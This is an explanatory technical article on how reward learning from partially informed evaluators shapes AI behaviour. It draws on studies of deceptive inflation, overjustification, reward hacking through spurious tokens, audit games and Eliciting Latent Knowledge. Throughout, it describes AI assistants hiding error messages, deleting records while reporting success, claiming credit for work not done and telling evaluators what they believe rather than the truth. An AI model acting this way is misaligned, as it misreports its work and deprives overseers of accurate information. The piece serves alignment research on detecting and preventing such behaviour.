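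The evaluator's belief also affects which policy training produces. Filan pointed out that if he thinks a robot has an 80% chance of being deceptive, it will learn to work to prove its honesty, possibly to the point of overjustification. If he thinks the chance is 1%, it will learn to deceive him. He would be wrong in both cases, because his belief is right only if it leads to a policy that matches it. Emmons replied that he and his co-authors had considered choosing the evaluator's belief strategically, so that training on it leads to better behaviour, but had not analysed how training would reach a belief and policy that match.

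### Foresight and hindsight

Lang and colleagues do not model an AI that changes the evaluator's beliefs by telling the evaluator something. They assume that observations depend only on the state of the world and not directly on the AI's actions. This excludes, in their example, an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely assures the owner that the savings are growing. In their model, the AI can mislead the evaluator only by changing the world that the evaluator observes, for instance by keeping an error out of a log. However, one could count a message as part of the world. The evaluator would then observe the whole message, and B would describe how far the evaluator trusts it.

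Liang and colleagues put this influence at the centre of their model. In their setting, a user first talks to an AI and then acts, for example by buying something. The value of the conversation lies in what happens afterwards. They define two ways to estimate it. Let x be the state of the world when the conversation ends, including facts that the user doesn't know, and let z be the user's state of mind at that point. U(x, z) is the total reward, by the user's own standards, that the user can expect from acting on z when the world is really in state x. Then

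foresight value = sum over all x of b(x | z) · U(x, z)

hindsight value = sum over all x of w(x) · U(x, z)

Here b is the user's belief after the conversation, and w is the belief of a world model, an AI that predicts what will happen. Liang and colleagues call the second quantity, in full, "AI-expected hindsight value" because it predicts what hindsight would show. The user's state of mind appears in both formulas because it determines what the user does next. In the foresight value it also determines how well the user expects things to turn out, so an AI can raise that value just by making the user more optimistic.

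In the television example, Liang and colleagues score a purchase that fails the shopper's requirement as −1, no purchase as 0, and the cheapest suitable product as 1. Suppose the chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, and the shopper, 95% sure that this is true and that no suitable television is cheaper, decides to buy it. The foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. A world model with the real specifications gives a hindsight value of −1. If the chatbot truthfully says that none of the televisions has 8K, the shopper buys nothing and both values are 0. Training on foresight therefore favours the false claim over the truth, and training on hindsight does the opposite.

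For this to work, the world model's predictions must not depend on the chatbot's claims, so Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of its prompt. Even an inaccurate world model then gives the chatbot no incentive to lie. If the world model wrongly gives the television a 20% chance of having 8K, the hindsight value of the purchase is −0.6 instead of −1, but the chatbot can't change that 20% by making false claims. However, the chatbot could still exploit the world model's mistakes by steering people towards products that it overrates.

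A simulation also has to stop at some point. Liang and colleagues calculate how much difference this can make. If the evaluator sees N steps of what follows, the difference in value between two courses of events is off by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step, and γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 9 if the evaluator sees only the first step (N = 0), about 1.1 for N = 20 and 0.05 for N = 50. With γ = 0.99, it is still about 60 for N = 50, when the total reward can be at most 100. If consequences matter long after the conversation, a short simulation guarantees very little.

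## Calculating the rewards for correct and incorrect answers

Suppose an AI assistant has to delete duplicate records from a customer database. The evaluator reads its report but does not open the database. The assistant can give one of three answers:

- Answer A deletes only the duplicates and reports that the job is done. Its true return is 1.
- Answer B comes with the same report, but the assistant has also deleted some records that had no duplicate. Its true return is −1.
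- Answer C deletes only the duplicates and attaches a list pairing every deleted record with the copy that remains. The list proves that the work is sound, but it takes effort to produce and to read, so the true return is 0.8.

The evaluator believes that a clean report describes sound work with probability b. The perceived return of a clean report, whether from A or B, is therefore b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−1) = 2b − 1. Answer C earns 0.8 regardless of b, because the evaluator does not have to guess when given the list.

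An evaluator with b = 0.95 gives A and B a reward of 0.9, so both beat C. An evaluator with b = 0.6 gives them 0.2, and C wins. The switch comes where 2b − 1 = 0.8, at b = 0.9. With β = 5, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of preferring the damaging answer B to the proven answer C:

- σ(5 × (0.9 − 0.8)), or about 0.62, for the evaluator with b = 0.95
- σ(5 × (0.2 − 0.8)), or about 0.05, for the evaluator with b = 0.6
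- σ(5 × (−1 − 0.8)), or about 0.0001, for an evaluator who sees the database

Both evaluators who rely on the report choose between A and B by coin toss. A reward model trained on either evaluator's choices would therefore learn to score A and B equally, even if its input included the full record of deletions.

Where the evaluator switches depends on the stakes. If the hidden damage were worth −9 instead of −1, the evaluator would prefer the proof at any b below 0.98. If the damage stayed at −1 but the proof reduced the reward by 0.02 instead of 0.2, the switch would come at b = 0.99.

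The switch at 0.9 is also correct, provided that training cannot distinguish A from B, because the choice is then between C and a mixture of A and B. If a share f of the clean reports describes sound work, the mixture has an average true return of 2f − 1, which exceeds 0.8 only when f is above 0.9. An evaluator whose b matches f therefore picks the better option, at least until training changes f and b becomes outdated. But this evaluator still cannot get the best result, which is A every time.

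Lang and colleagues found the same kind of switch in their software example, where the assistant stops hiding error messages once the evaluator is suspicious enough of a log without errors. In a second example, the assistant can turn on verbose logging, which the evaluator would rather not read after a success. If the evaluator doubts plain logs too much, training favours verbose logging anyway, which is called overjustification. Answer C is the equivalent here, because training on the evaluator with b = 0.6 leads to a return of 0.8 when a return of 1 was available.

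### When the damaging answer looks slightly better

A tie between A and B does not push the policy towards B, but hidden damage can also make an answer look better. Suppose the database contains three records that are hard to classify. Answer A leaves them alone and mentions them in its report, while B deletes them and so has nothing to mention. The evaluator now believes that A's report describes sound work with probability 0.95 and B's with probability 0.97, so the perceived returns are 0.90 and 0.94.

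With β = 5, the evaluator prefers B to A with probability σ(0.2), or about 0.55. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns this small preference and gives B a reward 0.04 higher than A's, although B's true return is lower by 2.

The calculation assumes the evaluator's beliefs are fixed. An answer that argues for its own correctness could strengthen the evaluator's belief that it is correct, and an evaluator who can be persuaded this way needs a different reward rule.

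### Approving or rejecting one answer at a time

Many systems reward an answer with 1 if the evaluator approves it and 0 otherwise. The expected reward of an answer is then simply its approval rate, and the incentive to be correct is the difference between two approval rates:

J = approval rate of correct answers − approval rate of incorrect answers

Statisticians call this Youden's index (J). An evaluator who approves 90% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones has J = 0.5, half the incentive a perfect evaluator would give. If the only errors are random flips with probability ε, J equals 1 − 2ε, which is also the factor by which flips shrink the margin in comparisons.

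To apply this to the database example, suppose the evaluator chooses between approving each answer and rejecting it, and that rejecting is worth 0. The probability of approval is then σ(β × perceived return). The random evaluator in the table has β = 0, and the others have β = 5.

| Evaluator | A (correct, plain) | B (hidden damage) | C (correct, with proof) | A minus B | C minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
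| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Confident (b = 0.95) | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.982 | 0 | −0.007 |
| Sceptical (b = 0.6) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fully informed | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.982 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The confident evaluator and the random one give almost the same incentives, even though one approves nearly everything and the other approves half. The sceptical evaluator rewards proof but does not reward A for being correct, and stricter standards would not change that. If the sceptic approved only answers that seemed better than 0.5, A and B would still have equal approval rates, at 0.18. C's rate would be 0.82, so its advantage over B would grow from 0.25 to 0.64.

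The size of J matters less than its sign, according to Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?* They analysed group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes whatever reward correct and incorrect answers have in common. What remains, on average, is an advantage for correct answers of

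J / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Dividing by the standard deviation can enlarge a tiny gap. If half the answers are B and half are C, the confident evaluator approves about 98.6% of them, so the standard deviation is only 0.12 and the gap grows from −0.007 to −0.06. This is still small, but it always favours the answers with hidden damage.

Let p be the share of incorrect answers. In Rad and colleagues' model, p changes at the rate

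−η × (J / standard deviation) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p falls towards 0, however small J is. If J is 0, p drifts without direction, and if J is negative, p rises towards 1. With half the answers incorrect, the evaluator with J = 0.5 produces about 52% of the speed of a perfect evaluator. Rad and colleagues summarise this as noise affecting the "rate" of learning but not its "fate". The formula also shows that nothing happens if p is exactly 1, because training cannot reinforce a correct answer that the policy never gives.

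They tested the prediction by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a small language model that was learning to write Python. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Even with a positive J, however, the runs with added errors did not reach the accuracy of the error-free run by the end of the experiment. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of imperfect automatic checkers, reports that at J = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

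That result suggests that false positives do more harm than false negatives at the same J, but the evidence is mixed. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives results for 25 combinations of the two error rates, also on programming tasks. With 40% false negatives and 5% false positives, the peak reward on unit tests was 0.891, and with the rates swapped it was 0.887. With 50% false negatives and 15% false positives, the peak was 0.860, and swapping the rates raised it to 0.886, so the run with more false positives did better. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

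### A positive average can hide a bad incentive

J fully describes the incentive only if an answer's chance of approval depends solely on whether it is correct. The database example breaks this condition because the sceptic approves A less often than C.

Suppose an evaluator approves 90% of correct answers. Nine in ten incorrect answers contain an obvious mistake, and the evaluator approves 10% of those. The remaining tenth look flawless but contain hidden damage, and the evaluator approves 99% of those. The overall false positive rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 99%, or about 19%, so J is 0.71 and the evaluator looks reliable. But an incorrect answer that looks flawless earns 0.99 on average, while a correct answer earns 0.90. As training removes the obvious mistakes, the false positive rate climbs towards 99% and J falls towards −0.09, even though the evaluator has not changed.

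Gupta and Joshi describe a similar shift in an automatic checker, which approved 32% of incorrect answers from a weak model and 83% of those from a stronger one. Finding out whether people's approval rates shift as much requires measurement.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when incorrect answers earn the same reward as correct ones or displace them. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that had the right answers but also approved any response containing a chosen word. With error-free rewards, the model got 85.6% of sums right, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary.

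When the word was "Certainly", accuracy stopped at 64.3%. The model learned to begin with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Once every attempt contained "Certainly", correct and incorrect sums all earned 1, tying as A and B do, so the model could learn nothing more from the rewards. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model replaced the arithmetic with something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output, rather than just inserting the word into a normal solution.

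Which of these happened depended on how often the model used the word before training and how much extra reward the word earned. The starting error rate did not predict the outcome, and the collapse occurred even though the checker made few false approvals at first. A word that earned approval only half the time did not come to dominate the model's answers. Random errors at moderate rates mostly delayed learning. These experiments used an artificial checker, not people, but an evaluator who reliably approves a particular style of incorrect answer would produce the same rewards.

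### Splitting a reward into a true part and a spurious part

The economist Joshua Gans gives a more general description of such rewards. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the reward for an answer as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is the answer's true acceptability, the probability that it is acceptable for its purpose. The term s is a spurious feature, such as a confident tone, that evaluators reward but does not make the answer acceptable. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on q.

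The formula by itself is a very weak assumption, because we can choose s to make it hold for any reward and any α below 1. It is informative only if we know how s varies between answers, especially between those with the highest rewards.

Gans works through a case with α = 0.6 and three possible answers, which we call the good, the mediocre and the hack. Before training, the policy gives the hack only 2% of the time.

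| Answer | Probability before training | True acceptability q | Spurious feature s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward would look accurate if checked against the policy's ordinary answers. The correlation between r and q is 0.88, because nearly all the answers are good or mediocre and the reward ranks the good ones above the mediocre ones. But the hack has the highest reward, because compared with the good answer it loses 0.30 on the true part and gains 0.32 on the spurious part.

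To see what training does with these numbers, we need the policy that best balances reward against the drift penalty. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability before training) × exp(r / λ)

where λ is the weight of the penalty. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Gans proves that average acceptability falls to 0.4 as λ approaches 0. Working out the values in between shows that it rises first:

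| λ | Good | Mediocre | Hack | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 92% | 2% | 7% | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.400 |

At first, training mainly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Once those are gone, the only way left to raise the reward is to replace good answers with the hack. Below a λ of about 0.008, the trained policy is worse than the untrained one. This decline can't be detected from the average reward, which rises from 0.619 to 0.634 as λ falls from 0.035 to 0.005, while average acceptability drops from 0.862 to 0.555.

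A theorem by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explains the reversal. They prove that for any property of an answer, the change in its average after this kind of training is exactly

covariance of the property with exp(r / λ), divided by the average of exp(r / λ)

with both quantities calculated on the untrained policy's answers. When λ is large, exp(r / λ) is nearly a straight line in r, so the direction of change depends on the ordinary covariance between reward and property. In Gans's case that covariance is positive, and acceptability rises. When λ is small, the exponential gives enormous weight to the very highest rewards. At λ = 0.005, the hack's weight is 55 times that of the good answer, which more than makes up for its being rare. The correlation in ordinary answers therefore predicts the effect of weak optimisation and can be wrong about strong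 optimisation.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives a related guarantee that the true improvement is at least the correlation times the average reward, in suitable units, minus a term that grows as the trained policy moves away from the original. A correlation of 0.88 is enough to guarantee improvement when the policy changes only a little, but moving all the probability to an answer that used to appear 2% of the time is a very large change.

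Developers could stop at λ = 0.035 if they knew where the peak was, but they can't find it without the true acceptability, which they don't have. For this reason, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the drift penalty as a last-resort hedge. It also notes that some recent large training runs have worked without one.

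In the database example, the damaging answer B has a slightly higher reward than A, and the same formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the policy starts with A and C at 49% each and B at 2%, and the rewards are 0.90 for A, 0.80 for C and 0.94 for B. At λ = 0.1, B remains far rarer than A. Below a λ of about 0.0125, B becomes more common than A.

### Occasional audits

Someone could also open the database now and then. Suppose this happens with probability a, independently of the answer, and that an audited answer earns its true return instead of its perceived one. If A and B look identical, their average rewards are

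A: (1 − a)(2b − 1) + a

B: (1 − a)(2b − 1) − a

With an audit rate of a, A's average reward exceeds B's by 2a, whatever the evaluator believes. Without audits, neither the confident evaluator nor the sceptical one gave A any advantage over B. With 10% of answers audited, the confident evaluator gives A an average of 0.91, C 0.80 and B 0.71, which is the correct order. B falls below C once audits exceed about 5%. If B looks slightly better than A, with rewards of 0.94 and 0.90 before auditing, auditing about 2% of answers cancels B's advantage.

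Audits help much less when the evaluator is too sceptical. With b = 0.6 and 10% of answers audited, A earns 0.28 and C still earns 0.80. The audit rate would have to exceed 75% for A to earn more than C. This is because an audit corrects a large error in B's favour when the evaluator is confident, whereas a sceptical evaluator undervalues A whenever an answer isn't audited.

These figures assume that audits happen at a fixed rate and are always right. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, drop both assumptions. They borrow from the economics of law enforcement, in which a potential offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and cost of being caught. One AI, the solver, answers questions, and another, the auditor, decides whether to send an answer for a closer check. The solver's incentive to behave well is

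a(r_A − r_M) − Ω

where r_A is the reward for an answer that passes a check or escapes one, r_M is the reward for an answer that fails, and Ω is whatever extra reward bad behaviour brings. With r_A − r_M = 2 and Ω = 0.04, the incentive becomes positive at an audit rate of 2%, in line with the calculation for B.

If the check makes mistakes, the first term shrinks. Agarwal and colleagues multiply it by the check's rejection rate for incorrect answers minus its rejection rate for correct ones. This difference is the approval-rate gap J, calculated for the person or process doing the checking. If a check rejects 80% of incorrect answers and 10% of correct ones, the gap is 0.7, and the necessary audit rate rises from 2% to 2.9%.

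The auditor must also be rewarded for auditing. Suppose it earns 1 for catching an incorrect answer, loses 0.5 for a false alarm, and loses 0.1 for each audit. Auditing has a positive expected reward only while fewer than 60% of answers are correct. Above that share, training leads the auditor to stop auditing, and the solver can return to bad behaviour. In the mixed equilibrium of this game, where neither side gains by changing strategy alone, a harsher penalty for the solver lowers the audit rate but does not change the share of correct answers, which depends on the auditor's rewards. For example, raising the reward for a catch from 1 to 10 increases that share from 60% to 94%. However, the equilibrium is not generally stable, so training may never converge to it.

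Agarwal and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model, one as a solver and the other as an auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor wrote a test meant to expose a bug or declined to object. Under one fixed set of rewards, the auditor declined to object 99.7% of the time by about halfway through training, and it missed most incorrect programs.

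The team then used a control program to switch between eight sets of rewards based on how well each had worked on held-out problems. The share of attempts that were incorrect programs fell from 62% to 29%, while it stayed near 60% under fixed rewards. Part of the drop came from the solver declining more often, mostly on problems it would have got wrong. When the team forced it to answer the problems it had declined, 86% of its programs failed, compared with 58% on all problems. On a separate benchmark the solver also made fewer errors, but it declined so often that its overall score was lower than under one of the fixed schemes. The team trained each method only once. The control program also relied on tests that showed which programs were correct, which an evaluator who reads only a report does not have.

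### Why reviewed answers are not a representative sample

Auditing at random wastes most of the effort on correct answers. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose that the auditor screen every answer with little effort and flag those that seem wrong. A judge, who may be a person, then reviews every flagged answer and a random fraction ρ of the rest. Neither AI can predict which unflagged answers the judge will review, so the auditor cannot fully protect the solver by staying silent. The auditor can also lose reward when a random review exposes an error it did not flag.

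Suppose there are 1,000 answers, of which 200 are incorrect. The auditor flags 120 of the incorrect answers and 40 of the correct ones. With ρ = 10%, the judge also reviews 84 of the 840 unflagged answers, and about 8 of those 84 are incorrect. For simplicity, assume the judge is always right.

| | Answers | Reviewed | Incorrect among those reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 160 | 120 |
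| Not flagged | 840 | 84 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 244 | 128 |

Of the reviewed answers, 52% are incorrect, compared with 20% of all answers. Treating every unreviewed answer as correct gives an estimate of 12.8%, which is too low. A reward model trained on either set of labels would learn from data with the wrong share of incorrect answers.

Weighting each reviewed answer by one over its chance of review fixes this. Each flagged answer then counts once and each randomly reviewed answer counts ten times, so the estimated number of incorrect answers is 120 + 8 × 10 = 200. The estimate is right on average but noisy. With ρ = 10%, the estimated share of incorrect answers typically varies by about 3 percentage points around the true 20%. With ρ = 1%, each error found by random review counts as 100, and the estimate varies by about 9 points. If the judge makes mistakes, the weighting recovers the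 average of the judge's verdicts, which may differ from the true share of incorrect answers.

Screening can make the incentive much stronger for the same amount of reviewing. In this example, an incorrect answer has a 64% chance of being reviewed and a correct one has a 14.5% chance. If the judge rejects 80% of the incorrect answers they review and 10% of the correct ones, an incorrect answer is about 50 percentage points more likely to be rejected. Reviewing 244 answers at random would give a difference of only 17 points. The advantage depends on the auditor flagging incorrect answers more often than correct ones, and an auditor that did the opposite could reverse the incentive.

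Screening does not help with the damaging answer B if the auditor, like the evaluator, reads only the report. The auditor then flags A and B for review equally often, and B loses reward only if the judge opens the database.

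## Predicting what a model trained on these rewards will do

Once we know the rewards, we can predict how the trained policy will differ from the one the evaluator would have wanted. Lang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a trained policy that falls short of that policy must make the evaluator overestimate its results by more, reduce the evaluator's underestimation while achieving less, or do both.

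### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For each outcome, two quantities measure how wrong the evaluator is:

overestimation error = max(0, perceived return − true return)

underestimation error = max(0, true return − perceived return)

An evaluator can't both overestimate and underestimate the same output, so at least one of the two errors is always zero. In the database example, the confident evaluator perceives a return of 0.9 in every clean report. This evaluator underestimates the sound answer A, worth 1, by 0.1, and overestimates the damaging answer B, worth −1, by 1.9. Averaging each error over everything a policy does gives the policy's average overestimation and underestimation.

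Lang and colleagues then compare the policy with a reference policy. The policy exhibits deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and average perceived return are both higher than the reference policy's. It exhibits overjustification if its average underestimation error and average true return are both lower than the reference policy's.

Scott Emmons illustrated deceptive inflation and overjustification to Filan with a child who has to clean the house but would rather play. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation, because the house looks cleaner than it is. Carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents see it is overjustification. The parents' belief becomes more accurate, but the cleaning takes longer and they can't watch television in peace. Filan compared this to costly signalling in economics, where people give something up to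 prove something about themselves. Emmons pointed out that here the parents lose out, while the child gets the approval.

The definitions need a reference policy because every policy leaves people ignorant of something. In Emmons's example, a robot that stands still leaves us knowing less than one that reads the phone book aloud, but we wouldn't call standing still deceptive. He and his co-authors therefore use the policy with the highest average true return as the reference. They considered letting people choose any reference policy, but decided this could change the meaning of the definitions too much.

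It is less clear whether overjustification is always bad. Filan remarked that a developer who worries about an AI's mistakes and has to design the next version might want to be kept well informed. The definition can allow for this if the true return includes the value of the information. If informing people is then worth more than what the policy gives up to do it, the policy has a higher true return and is not overjustifying.

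### Why a policy that falls short must do one or the other

Let the best policy be one with the highest average true return, and the trained policy one with the highest average perceived return. Theorem 4.5 in Lang and colleagues' paper covers cases where neither policy is optimal by the other's standard. The trained policy must then exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best policy. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

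- Each state of the world always produces the same observation.
- The evaluator chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, using perceived returns.
- Developers fit the reward model as if the evaluator saw everything, and they have unlimited comparisons.
- Training finds a policy that maximises the fitted reward.

The proof is short:

1. For every outcome, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals the perceived return minus the true return.
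2. The same is therefore true of a policy's averages.
3. The trained policy has a higher average perceived return than the best policy and a lower average true return, so the gap between perceived and true return is larger for the trained policy.
4. The gap can be larger only if overestimation is higher or underestimation is lower. Higher overestimation, together with the higher perceived return, is deceptive inflation. Lower underestimation, together with the lower true return, is overjustification.

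In the database example, the sceptical evaluator underestimates answer A by 0.8, so training favours answer C, which comes with proof. This is overjustification, because switching from A to C reduces the underestimation to zero but lowers the true return by 0.2.

The definitions do not always match the everyday meaning of the words. When B looks slightly better than A, with perceived returns of 0.94 and 0.90, choosing B is deceptive inflation because the evaluator overestimates its return by 1.94. Choosing B also meets the formal definition of overjustification, even though B supplies no evidence, because the evaluator underestimates A by 0.10 and does not underestimate B, and B's true return is lower than A's.

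The theorem also does not cover ties. If A and B both look worth 0.90, A is optimal by both standards. A policy that chooses B does much more damage but does not count as deceptively inflating, because its perceived return is no higher than A's.

Real training stops before it reaches an optimum, which limits how far the theorem applies to actual systems. However, the argument needs an optimal policy and fixed observations only to establish that training produces a policy with the highest perceived return. The remaining steps work for any two policies where one has a higher perceived return but a lower true return. If evaluators' scores rise during training while the true return falls, the later policy must exhibit one of the two failures relative to the earlier one.

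An evaluator can also overestimate the chosen action without any loss, and vice versa. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the evaluator overestimates the chosen action, but it is still the best one available. In another, training picks an action that is better than it looks. A still better action was available, but it looked the same to the evaluator as a disastrous one.

The theorem also doesn't imply any intent to deceive. Emmons told Filan that the definition leaves out the AI's internal reasoning on purpose. Suppose a robot opens a refrigerator door and someone wrongly concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. If that person approves, training will reinforce opening the door, even if the robot has no model of what the person believes.

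### Example A: hiding a failed installation

Lang and colleagues worked through two examples, both based on the assistant that installs software. In the first, the assistant has installed the graphics driver, worth 1, and can stop, try to install CUDA with ordinary logging, or try with error messages switched off. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. A hidden failure subtracts a further r, because the evaluator dislikes hidden failures.

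The log shows a success either way, but a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping. Let h be the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure after seeing a log that mentions only the driver. The perceived return is then 1 − h(5 + r), compared with −4 for a failure that appears in the log. Hiding failures therefore looks better whenever

h < 5 / (5 + r)

The learned action switches at h = 0.83 when r = 1, the value used in the table, and at h = 0.5 when r = 5. An evaluator with a stronger dislike of hidden failures can therefore deter them with less suspicion. The installation's chance of success does not affect this threshold, but it does affect which action is truly best.

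| Chance of success | Action | Average true return | Perceived, h = 0.5 | Perceived, h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Install, ordinary logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Install, errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Install, ordinary logging | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Install, errors hidden | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

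When the installation has a 50% chance of success, ordinary logging is best. A model trained on the less suspicious evaluator's feedback learns to hide errors instead, and this evaluator overestimates the value of doing so by 1.5 on average. A model trained on the more suspicious evaluator's feedback learns to use ordinary logging.

More suspicion does not help when the chance of success is only 10%. Stopping is then the best choice, but the more suspicious evaluator takes the resulting log as a sign of a hidden failure. Training therefore favours an installation that will probably fail, carried out in full view to show that the assistant is not hiding anything. This is overjustification, and it lowers the average true return from 1 to −2.5.

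The model does not learn to stop at any value of h. An attempt with errors hidden looks the same to the evaluator as stopping if it fails, and much better if it succeeds, so it has the higher perceived return whenever success is possible.

### Example B: taking credit for work not done

In the second example, the assistant has installed Python, for a reward of 1, and may go on to install NumPy, a package for numerical computing. Lang and colleagues' formulas imply rewards of 5 for success and −1 for failure. Ordinary logging now records only errors, so a successful installation does not appear in the log. Verbose logging records successes too, but the long output then reduces the reward by r.

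If the log mentions only Python, the assistant may have stopped or may have installed NumPy without leaving a message. Let d be the probability that the evaluator gives to the second explanation, which makes the perceived return 1 + 5d. With a 50% chance of success and r = 1, the returns are:

| Action | Average true return | Perceived, d = 0.1 | Perceived, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
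| Install, ordinary logging | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Install, verbose logging | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A trusting evaluator gives the assistant credit for NumPy whether or not it installs it, so the assistant learns to stop. A distrustful evaluator makes verbose logging worthwhile. If p is the chance of success, the switch comes at

d = (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5

which is 0.3 for the numbers in the table. Ordinary logging is the best action, but it never wins. When the installation succeeds, the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped, and when it fails, the log shows an error. Stopping therefore always looks better unless the installation is certain to succeed.

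Lang and colleagues show that evaluators cannot always fix this by answering comparisons strategically. Suppose an AI can press one of three buttons. Button 1 always produces outcome 1, and button 2 always produces outcome 2. Button 3 is the best choice, and it usually produces outcome 3 but sometimes outcome 1. The evaluator cannot tell outcomes 2 and 3 apart. Whether the evaluator ranks their shared appearance above or below outcome 1, the AI will not press button 3. If the evaluator ranks it above, the AI presses button 2, which produces that appearance every time, and if the evaluator ranks it below, the AI presses button 1.

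### How well the predictions matched the experiments

Lang and colleagues tested both thresholds with a simulated evaluator, keeping the chance of success at 50% and varying r and the evaluator's belief. They fitted a reward for each state to the exact choice probabilities for every pair of outcomes, then calculated the policy that maximised these rewards.

In Example A, the learned action matched the prediction in every case. In Example B, it matched in all but four cases, in which the assistant used verbose logging although the theory predicted that it would stop. The paper does not explain these exceptions.

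A likely cause is that the reward model adds up a fixed reward for each state. Such a sum can reproduce the perceived returns exactly in Example A, but not in Example B. There, the evaluator's trust adds 5d to the value of installing Python and stopping, but nothing to the value of installing Python and visibly failing to install NumPy. Fixed rewards cannot fit both of these values and the values of the outcomes without Python. The best compromise undervalues stopping and overvalues the visible failure, which would favour verbose logging near the threshold. Theorem 4.5 excludes this problem by assuming that the reward model can represent any perceived return.

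Because the simulated evaluator followed the model by design, these experiments test the calculations but not whether the model describes human evaluators accurately.

### Answering what the evaluator believes

An AI that only answers questions can learn to satisfy the evaluator in a similar way. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault, which people watch through cameras. A thief could fool them by putting a picture of the diamond in front of a lens. The developers want to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there, so they train it on cases where they know the answer.

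The AI could fit that training equally well by reporting what it knows about the diamond or by working out what a person watching the cameras would conclude. Christiano, Cotra and Xu called an AI that does the latter a "human simulator". The two methods would give different answers only once someone had fooled the cameras.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised this argument as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable given what it observes. For example, a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time is honest when repeating their call, even when the call is wrong. If an AI is capable enough and has enough information to identify the right answer, its honest answers are also truthful.

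In Friedl and colleagues' model, the evaluator has a best guess at the correct answer, and the AI gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. An evaluation simulator is an AI that gives the answer the evaluator would judge correct. Friedl and colleagues chose this broad term because the feedback may not come from a person. They call an AI "robustly capable" if it always behaves in the way that earns the highest expected reward, even when circumstances change.

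One example is an AI that learns to say whether computer programs are correct and is rewarded for matching a human engineer's verdicts. Suppose some programs contain a subtle timing bug, and the engineer calls 80% of these correct. An AI that recognises the bug earns 0.2 on average for saying "incorrect" and 0.8 for saying "correct". If the engineer instead gets a random 30% of verdicts wrong, the AI earns 0.7 on average for saying "incorrect" about a faulty program and 0.3 for saying "correct", so the honest answer earns more.

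The engineer's mistakes about timing bugs are learnable, meaning that, given what the AI can see, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. With only two possible answers, mistakes are learnable when the evaluator is wrong more than half the time on programs the AI can recognise, that is, when the flip rate is above one half. By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable AI is an evaluation simulator.

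The theorem holds for almost all settings in which the AI makes a single decision, the best decision depends on circumstances, and the decision affects nothing except the reward. It therefore does not directly cover an assistant whose answers change what people do next. The word "every" is also justified only if the AI maximises its reward perfectly. A less thoroughly trained AI might never learn that the engineer misses timing bugs.

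### Faultless feedback and the indifference assumption

Developers might respond by training only on programs the engineer can judge reliably. An honest AI and an evaluation simulator then give the same answers throughout training, so they earn the same reward. They differ only later, when they assess a program with a bug the engineer would miss. The honest AI says "incorrect" and the simulator says "correct".

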